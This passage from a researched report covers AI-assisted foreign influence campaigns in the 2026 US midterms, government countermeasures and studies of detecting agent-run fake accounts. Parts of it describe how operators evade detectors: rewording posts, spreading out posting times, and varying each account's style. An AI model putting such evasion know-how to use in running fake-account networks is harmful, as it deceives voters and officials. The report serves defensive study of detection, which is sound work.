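Better briefings for Congress don't necessarily help the people who run elections. In May, Warner asked how an intelligence finding would reach local officials now that CISA had lost roughly 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce. Three weeks before the vote, states and companies were still reporting less federal help (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*). Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect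 U.S. elections*, ProPublica).

### Tools against a foreign network

The government had dealt with a similar operation before. In July 2024, the Justice Department announced warrants to search 968 X accounts that belonged to a Russian bot farm. An editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the development of the bot farm's software, Meliorator, which used AI to create personas and helped to run them. The department also seized two web domains that the operators had used to create the email addresses they needed to register accounts on X. X suspended the accounts the department had identified. The FBI and its partners in Canada and the Netherlands published a technical description of the software.

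Nothing comparable has followed the Times article. The government is not known to have used any of its powers against the four campaigns, though it can use some of those powers in secret.

**Private warnings.** Officials can tell a platform which accounts they suspect and why. Just before the 2018 midterms, Facebook blocked about 115 accounts on Facebook and Instagram after a tip from US law enforcement. In the Iranian case, the only known exchange was Meta sharing its findings with law enforcement. A tip may have helped the platforms find IntelEye's accounts, but no one has confirmed this.

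**Public attribution.** In 2024, intelligence officials held regular briefings and publicly blamed Russia for fake videos within days. The finding that Iran and China backed two of the 2026 campaigns is public only because unnamed people told a newspaper. A formal statement could have named the responsible agency or contractor and made the government accountable for the claim. It might also have revealed how the government collected the intelligence, which is the usual reason for keeping such findings secret.

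The Treasury can impose sanctions that freeze a foreign operator's assets in the United States and prohibit Americans from doing business with it. On 31 December 2024, it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that worked with Russian military intelligence. The organisation had built its own server for generative AI tools so that hosting companies couldn't block them. The Treasury therefore had a precedent for sanctioning an operator that ran AI on its own server. However, sanctions don't shut the server down, and Iranian state bodies are already under so many that another would change little.

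**Indictments.** Prosecutors charged two Iranians in 2021 over a campaign that sent threatening emails to American voters while posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group. Such cases rarely reach trial because Iran doesn't hand over its citizens, but prosecutors can use an indictment to make evidence public. That would have been especially useful here, since Meta and the Times's sources disagree about whether AI agents ran the Iranian accounts. Posting political memes under a false name is not usually a crime in itself, so prosecutors would need something more, such as hacking, identity theft or secret work for a foreign government. In the memo disbanding the FBI task force, Bondi also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges against unregistered foreign agents only in cases that resembled traditional espionage.

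**Seizing domains.** In September 2024, the Justice Department seized 32 domains used by Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that imitates news sites. Seizures disrupt an operation that depends on its own websites, at least until it registers new ones. The Iranian network posted memes on Instagram and isn't known to have had a website. If its operators registered accounts through their own email domains, as the Meliorator group did, the department could try to seize those.

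**Export restrictions.** The Commerce Department can require a licence to sell American technology to a foreign company. It imposed this requirement in 2021 on NSO Group, the former employer of IntelEye's founders. The same measure could make business harder for an Israeli influence firm. Restrictions on selling chips to Chinese developers may slow work on their next model but would not affect copies of existing models.

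Cyber Command could also break into the operators' own machines. CNN reported that the Election Security Group oversaw operations against Iranian hackers in 2020 and Russian propaganda companies in 2024. This is the only one of these tools that could directly disable an open-weight model on a private server in Iran. The operators could download the model again within hours, but they might lose the logins and instructions for their accounts. The public wouldn't necessarily know if Cyber Command did this in 2026.

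### What officials may ask of a platform

The First Amendment prevents the government from suppressing lawful speech, and officials can't avoid this limit by forcing a company to do it for them. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. A New York regulator had allegedly threatened insurers to make them stop doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Court held that officials may criticise a view and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not threaten punishment to suppress it.

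In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, two states and five social media users sued federal officials, including some at the White House, the FBI and CISA, for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Lower courts sided with the plaintiffs and restricted the officials' contact with the companies. The Supreme Court reversed, ruling six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown that the officials had caused the removal of their posts and were likely to cause more harm in future. The platforms had often made their own decisions, and some had started restricting such posts before the officials contacted them.

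The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had broken the law, so it is inaccurate to cite *Murthy* as proof of censorship or as approval of everything the officials did. The three dissenting justices thought that at least one user had standing and that the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

An official could lawfully send Meta a list of 35 usernames with evidence that Iranians were running them, and leave the decision to Meta. Threatening Meta with an antitrust case unless it removed the accounts would probably be unlawful. Repeated, angry requests without an explicit threat are harder to judge, because the Supreme Court didn't settle in *Murthy* how much pressure is unlawful. In 2024, the Justice Department published a summary of the FBI's procedures for warning platforms about such accounts, in which it told companies that they could decide whether to act.

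Operators in Iran have no First Amendment rights, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad can't claim them. But Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas, and a list of suspected accounts can include real Americans' accounts by mistake. A warning should therefore include evidence that the platform can check.

Legal uncertainty can keep officials from giving even lawful warnings. In July 2023, a judge restricted federal agencies' contact with platforms but made an exception for foreign attempts to influence elections. The agencies still stopped sharing information with Meta about foreign election interference until the following year. On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered federal officials not to take part in unconstitutional censorship of Americans. The order doesn't prohibit tips about foreign accounts, but a cautious official might still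 decide that contacting a platform isn't worth the risk.

### What happened in the midterms

No US official or research group is known to have identified an agent-run campaign in the midterms. Foreign operators may not have used agents, or nobody may have recognised them. Drozdiak's sources, who were familiar with US intelligence, said that Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who supported Ukraine, China was concentrating on races that mattered to its relations with the United States, and Iran was trying to weaken trust in the electoral system. In the first half of the year, the network that Meta removed had been posting anti-Republican memes, so Iran's aim had apparently changed, or a different group was doing the work.

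The best-documented foreign operation relied mainly on people with large followings. On 20 October, an account created the month before posted two fake videos on X accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian group that often films actors and uses AI to replace their faces. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three much larger accounts posted one of the videos, and it had about 857,000 views within a day, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

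A simple script could have run the 15 bots, since they are only known to have shared a post. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. This was faster than most takedowns, but hundreds of thousands of people had probably already seen the video. Google's and Microsoft's chatbots had also repeated the false accusation. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give such a claim more authority than a social media post can. AI helped to make the video and spread its claim, but nobody reported that an agent had planned or run the operation.

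Four days before the vote, the network analysis firm Graphika also reported that X accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign, were posing as American voters and questioning the integrity of elections. One account with more than 200,000 followers had presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked it or bought it. Linvill saw "no chance" that the campaign would decisively influence a real political conversation and called it "famously bad" at imitating Americans, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). Language models could make the imitations more convincing, although Graphika's reported findings didn't mention agents.

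Propaganda may also work without changing minds. Linvill, Patrick Warren and their colleagues studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 had spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, such as one about his wife buying a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could measure the story's spread by counting the posts on X that did. On average, each story made up about 8% of all conversation about Zelensky in the week after it appeared, Linvill said in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). A keyword count includes posts that debunk a story, so the 8% doesn't show how many people believed it. But an operator who only wants people to talk about a subject might find hundreds of agents useful even if they persuade no one.

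The public may wait much longer for an official account of the midterms. Under an executive order Trump signed in 2018, the intelligence director has 45 days after an election to assess foreign interference, so the 2026 assessment would be due by 18 December. But the agencies completed their assessment of the 2024 election in January 2025, and it was still classified in September 2026, when *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported its findings, citing sources.

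## What the episode showed about detecting agent-run accounts

In its August report, Meta was fairly confident that platforms can still find fake accounts when AI does much of the work. Meta wrote that looking at how accounts behave still works because behavioural signals are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". Meta also thought that shortages of skill, technology and organisation were holding back operators who wanted to automate everything, much as they hold back ordinary companies that adopt AI.

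Meta cautioned that it had not yet seen operators use agents "extensively at scale", so its methods had hardly been tested against them. It also described the defenders' advantage as real but "likely not indefinite", and expected the next phase to depend less on the quality of posts than on scale and speed of adaptation. Defenders can automate too, and Meta had already used language models to enforce its rules against a terrorist organisation that was trying to return to its platforms.

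The opposing worry is that agents can vary whatever the defenders measure. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains that investigators usually look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. An agent can avoid this similarity by giving each account its own slang, photo and posting schedule.

Schroeder's group uses the term "malicious AI swarm" only for agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. None of the four campaigns in the Times article is known to have met all these conditions. The group's paper is an argument about where the technology is heading and doesn't report an experiment. The group describes detection as an arms race in which defenders can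 make attacks more expensive but can't prevent them all.

A month after the Times article, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) still reported "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while AI supplies volume and translation. The Israeli "Mother-Child" network seems to have worked roughly this way.

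### Why the known cases can't settle the question

Meta's evidence that behavioral detection works comes from the networks it caught, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed. The August report could contain the same nine case studies whether operators ran 10 or 90 networks on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026.

The crudeness of the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described is also weak evidence of how well agents can imitate people. Investigators would find only crude campaigns if all agents were still bad at it, but they would also find mostly crude ones if some agents were very good, because the better campaigns would be harder to detect. The lack of sophisticated examples is not evidence that sophisticated campaigns exist, either.

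Researchers who test detection methods have the same problem, because their examples of fake accounts are often ones that platforms have removed. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that such examples are incomplete and biased towards what platforms already know how to detect. A new method can score well on them by finding the careless operators that platforms had already caught.

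Measuring what share of fake accounts a platform catches requires knowing how many there were. IntelEye knew this for its own 10,000 accounts, but it isn't clear whether the platforms disabled the 9,000 that didn't work. Other researchers have tried to address this problem by searching a platform independently or by creating artificial campaigns whose member accounts they know.

### Two Six's study of X

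The most relevant independent search is *More Sophistication, Less Slop* by Two Six Technologies, a contractor that sells this kind of analysis. *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Two Six's staff used their own judgment and machine learning models to pick out accounts that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, hid any link to those governments, and were either automated or pretending to be someone else.

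Posting by these accounts fell by half between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. Two Six concluded that operators were not widely using agents to open accounts, either because they lacked the skills or because X's protections were good enough to stop them. The operators were reusing old accounts instead. One account created in 2024 identified itself with the United States and later shared a video smearing the Armenian prime minister during Armenia's elections.

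The accounts had also begun to post more like people. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. This gives some support to the worry about timing, although an operator doesn't need an agent to do it, since a script can also stop posting at midnight. The change also makes the fall in posting harder to interpret, because an operator may post less to avoid detection.

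A steady number of accounts is weak evidence about who opened them. If X removed 3,000 accounts and agents opened 3,000 replacements, the total wouldn't change. Two Six also left out disposable accounts made to push a single story and accounts that comment only on another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. The study therefore couldn't have found the Iranian network or IntelEye's accounts, and it might have missed the Chinese campaign. The study is decent evidence that agents hadn't taken over the established Russian and Chinese networks on X, but it can't confirm or refute the Times's report.

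Two Six reports that its models have an average precision of 86% and an average recall of 83%. At that precision, about 1,400 of every 10,000 accounts they flag would not be fake. Recall is the share of fake accounts that the models find, and a company can only calculate it on accounts it has already labelled. The 83% may therefore not apply to fakes unlike any that Two Six has seen.

Its totals are also far below the 200,000 accounts in the Chinese bot farm that Nitzberg reported on. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Two Six counted only accounts that were active over time and at least sometimes posted on certain themes, while X counted every account in the farm.

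### Experiments with artificial campaigns

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would coordinate without a person directing them. It used a simulated social network of 50 agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds, in which the agents could post, comment, share and follow.

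The researchers gave the ten campaigners different amounts of information. In one version the campaigners knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to discuss results and agree on tactics. The researchers ran each version three times.

Telling the agents who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as letting them plan together. The share of the campaigners' reposts that were of each other's posts rose from 82% to 96% when they knew their teammates, compared with 94% when they planned together. Their posts were also much more alike in meaning than ordinary users' posts, with similarity scores of around 0.9 compared with about 0.6.

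That is fairly good news for defenders, because agents working together left the kind of pattern that investigators look for. But nobody had told these agents to hide, and an operator could instruct them to repost each other less and write about other things. Hiding would probably mean fewer reposts from ordinary users, since the campaigners who knew their teammates got about 1.02 of these per post, up from 0.75. But those users were also language models, so the gain may not carry over to real people.

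To test the detectors, Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where a channel broadcasts to its subscribers. The channels covered the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, and the messages dated from March to August 2025. The researchers then added fake campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the data but posted nothing on Telegram. A language model wrote the fake channels' posts, which mixed ordinary news with invented stories, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid.

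They scored each detector by how reliably it ranked the fake channels above the genuine ones. A score of 1.00 is perfect, and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Score against a careless campaign | What the operator changes | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Rewords every post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
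| Similar meaning, in any wording or language | 1.00 | Posts a vague story once a day instead of four times | 0.87–0.94 |

The first two changes took an operator almost no effort. The third detector was much harder to evade, and translating half of a campaign's posts into Russian didn't help the fake channels at all.

Even in those quiet campaigns, where the scores were 0.87 to 0.94, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. The fakes ranked above most genuine channels but below the genuine channels that were most alike, such as those relaying the same news agencies.

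The researchers also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where language models wrote everything, and every detector failed. The simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. If more real people let AI write their posts, detectors that compare meaning could get worse on real platforms too, though probably by much less.

These experiments suggest that outside researchers who can see only posts will struggle to find a patient campaign that uses a language model, and that platforms will depend more on private evidence that outsiders can't check. They don't refute Meta's assessment, because Antonakaki and Ioannidis used only what anyone can read on Telegram, while Meta can also see logins, devices and sign-up details.

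### Why a good test can still be mostly wrong

Detection is also hard because most accounts are genuine. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and a test catches 83% of the fakes, matching Two Six's average recall, but wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts. The test would flag 830 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

The platform could flag an account only if it fails two tests of this quality. If the tests are independent, 83% of the 830 fakes, or 689, also fail the second test, as do 1% of the 9,990 genuine accounts, or about 100. About 87% of the flagged accounts are then fake, but the platform misses 311 fakes instead of 170.

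The assumption that the two tests make independent errors is weak. Suppose the first test looks for connections through data centres and the second for activity at odd hours. A nurse who works nights and uses a VPN may fail both, and so may an American abroad who connects through a server back home. If the second test flags one in five of the genuine accounts that failed the first, the number wrongly flagged by both rises from about 100 to about 2,000.

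| Method | Fakes caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 830 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two independent tests | 689 | about 100 | 87% |
| Two tests that share some mistakes | 689 | about 2,000 | 26% |

The share of flagged accounts that are fake also depends on how common fakes are among the accounts tested. If half the accounts in a group are fake, about 99% of those flagged by the single test will be fake. A company can therefore report high precision on a balanced sample but get much lower precision across a whole platform. Two Six's 86% isn't comparable with the 8% in the example because Two Six searched among accounts that shared certain kinds of political content, where fakes are probably much more common.

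A bot detector's test results also depend on which genuine accounts the bots are compared with. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests often exaggerate detectors' performance because they sample genuine users at random. A typical user who posts twice a month is easy to tell from a bot. The paper recommends comparing bots with very active genuine users, who are the people a platform is most likely to ban by mistake. It also warns that detectors often fail when the bots' invented identities change.

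### Evidence from whole networks

Investigators can do better by asking whether a group of accounts belongs together, which is how Meta prepares its takedowns. A single account that connects through a data centre proves little, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for 35 accounts that share a hosting company, signed up in the same week and keep boosting each other. The amount of evidence also grows faster than the group, because investigators can compare every pair of accounts. The 35 accounts in the Iranian network form 595 pairs.

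*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) works out when such a group can be detected at all. For every pair of accounts that acted on the same thing, such as a link or a hashtag, it measures how close in time their actions were. It compares this with randomly redrawn times to estimate how often the actions would be that close by chance, and converts the result into a score. Unrelated pairs average zero, while coordinated pairs average a higher number, μ, which is the strength of the signal.

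For a group of *k* accounts hidden among *n*, a search through every possible group will succeed, roughly, if

μ > 2√(ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, a coordinated group of ten needs an average score of about 1.75 to be detected, but a group of 100 needs only about 0.43. Large networks can therefore be caught even when they are much more careful. In practice nobody can search every possible group, and faster methods need a stronger signal or a larger group.

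Combining different kinds of evidence lowers the threshold further. With *M* independent signals of equal strength, the required strength falls by a factor of √*M*, so four signals halve it. A network that researchers can't detect from its hashtags, links, replies or reposts alone might be detectable from all four combined. The formula assumes the signals are independent, as the two-test example did, so four measurements of the same habit would help little more than one.

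Iannucci and colleagues also tried their method on 26 known influence operations, using seven kinds of activity. They found that a tight cluster of accounts is poor evidence of an operation on its own. Ordinary users can form one too, such as football fans who post within seconds of a goal. The search methods almost always returned a group significantly more connected than chance would predict, even when it wasn't the influence operation.

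The test results depend on what researchers count as normal behavior. One version of the test allowed for each account's usual hours, and another allowed for many people reacting at once to a popular post. For most kinds of activity, changing this assumption changed whether the activity appeared detectable. Investigators therefore have to explain what innocent behavior they ruled out, but platforms rarely publish this.

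For agent-run accounts, this favours defenders when the network is large and its accounts work together, because hundreds of accounts boosting the same posts produce many pairs of accounts. Ten accounts that act slowly and never interact are much harder to find, but running them that way loses most of the advantage of using agents.

### The cost of mistakes

Meta's problems with automated moderation show how much a wrongful ban can hurt an account's owner. Constantin reported that a couple in Portugal ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. The couple appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told them they couldn't request another review.

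More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. The 13% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many people are affected. If staff made 100,000 mistakes, the new tools would still make 87,000.

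The bans in these reports were for alleged fraud or child exploitation material, not for running an influence operation. They are evidence that mistaken bans do harm and are hard to reverse, but not of how often Meta mistakes people for agents. In another of Constantin's cases, which is closer to the problem of bought and stolen accounts, Meta deleted the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a community group, after hackers had seized them. If agents post from hijacked accounts, a platform can correctly identify an account as part of a network and still punish its real owner.

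Mistakes may also fall unevenly across political groups. In the Telegram experiment, a detector set to find 80% of the channels in the quietest campaign wrongly flagged about 17% of genuine channels overall. It flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording during the June 2025 war, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Only eight channels were Israeli, so the exact percentages mean little, but a platform that used either detector without checking could easily face accusations of bias.

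Detectors can also wrongly flag people who believe a campaign's message. When the researchers let simulated channels see the campaign's posts, some began repeating its stories in their own words. Of the 65 or so genuine channels that the detector wrongly flagged in those runs, around 11 had repeated the stories this way. A detector that looks only at content can't easily distinguish members of the network from people the campaign has persuaded.

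Platforms can reduce the harm by choosing a milder response than a ban when the evidence is weak, such as asking for proof of identity or limiting an account's reach until a person has checked it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. But if only 8% of the labelled accounts were fake, as in the example above, most of the labels would be false accusations, and some users would surely use them to dismiss people they disagree with.

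### The accounts that defended Nvidia

Outsiders can still find some networks from public posts alone. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published on 10 November 2026, describes more than 400 apparent fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, carried out the investigation. The accounts had posted thousands of times since November 2025, mostly to oppose limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and had also defended the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

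The accounts repeated themselves and each other in ways that an agent with a memory could probably avoid. After a critical news report about Huang, six accounts made the same argument in nearly the same words. One account posted the same reply to a member of Congress three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States, but for nearly all of those it warned that the location might not be accurate, which suggests a VPN or proxy.

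Posts that favour a company aren't evidence that the company paid for them. Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The same accounts supported other causes, including the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and could not identify their source.

The case is awkward for the platforms because The Midas Project could still find hundreds of the accounts, even though they had posted about Nvidia for about a year, repeated themselves and triggered X's own location warnings. Everything in the published findings could have been done without an agent, so the case isn't evidence that agents can evade detection. If anything, it suggests that operators don't yet need agents to keep their accounts on X.

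The investigation could also help measure how many agent-run accounts X misses. If X disclosed that it had flagged 100 of the 400 accounts before the investigation, that would suggest it catches about a quarter of similar accounts. This estimate assumes that X and the investigators found accounts independently, and it would be too high if both tended to find the careless ones. X is not known to have published such a figure.

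### Detection and effect

None of this shows how much influence the accounts had. A platform can miss a network that nobody reads, or remove one after millions of people have seen its posts. DiResta leaves open whether such campaigns change opinions, and reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaign. Better planning might matter more than extra accounts, but it wouldn't show up in an account's logins or posting times.

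Schroeder's group cites research finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The group notes that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which such a study might not capture. It also argues that AI could remove some of the cost and speed constraints that held the operation back.

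Most of the fake accounts in Two Six's study got almost no response, typically one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and got about 17 to 22 reactions per post, some of them from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72% of the popular accounts' posts were original, compared with 10% across all the fake accounts, so they supplied much of what the others spread. Removing these 15 or so accounts might do more good than removing thousands of the rest, though it would look trivial in a platform's enforcement statistics.

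Better text doesn't guarantee more influence. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues mention a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The operators got more output for their effort, but these results don't show that readers changed their minds.

Changing what people discuss may be easier than changing their minds, as in the Clemson study of false stories about Zelensky. Linvill, who co-wrote the study, told Dean Jackson of Tech Policy Press that it can sometimes be just as powerful, because policymakers may take what they see online for public opinion.

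The accounts that defended Nvidia seem well suited to misleading officials about what voters think. Dozens of them replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who advocates limits on chip sales, and others insulted senators and members of the House committee on China. If a senator's staff mistook those replies for the views of voters, the network could affect policy without persuading any voters. There is no public evidence that this happened, and a survey of public opinion wouldn't detect it.
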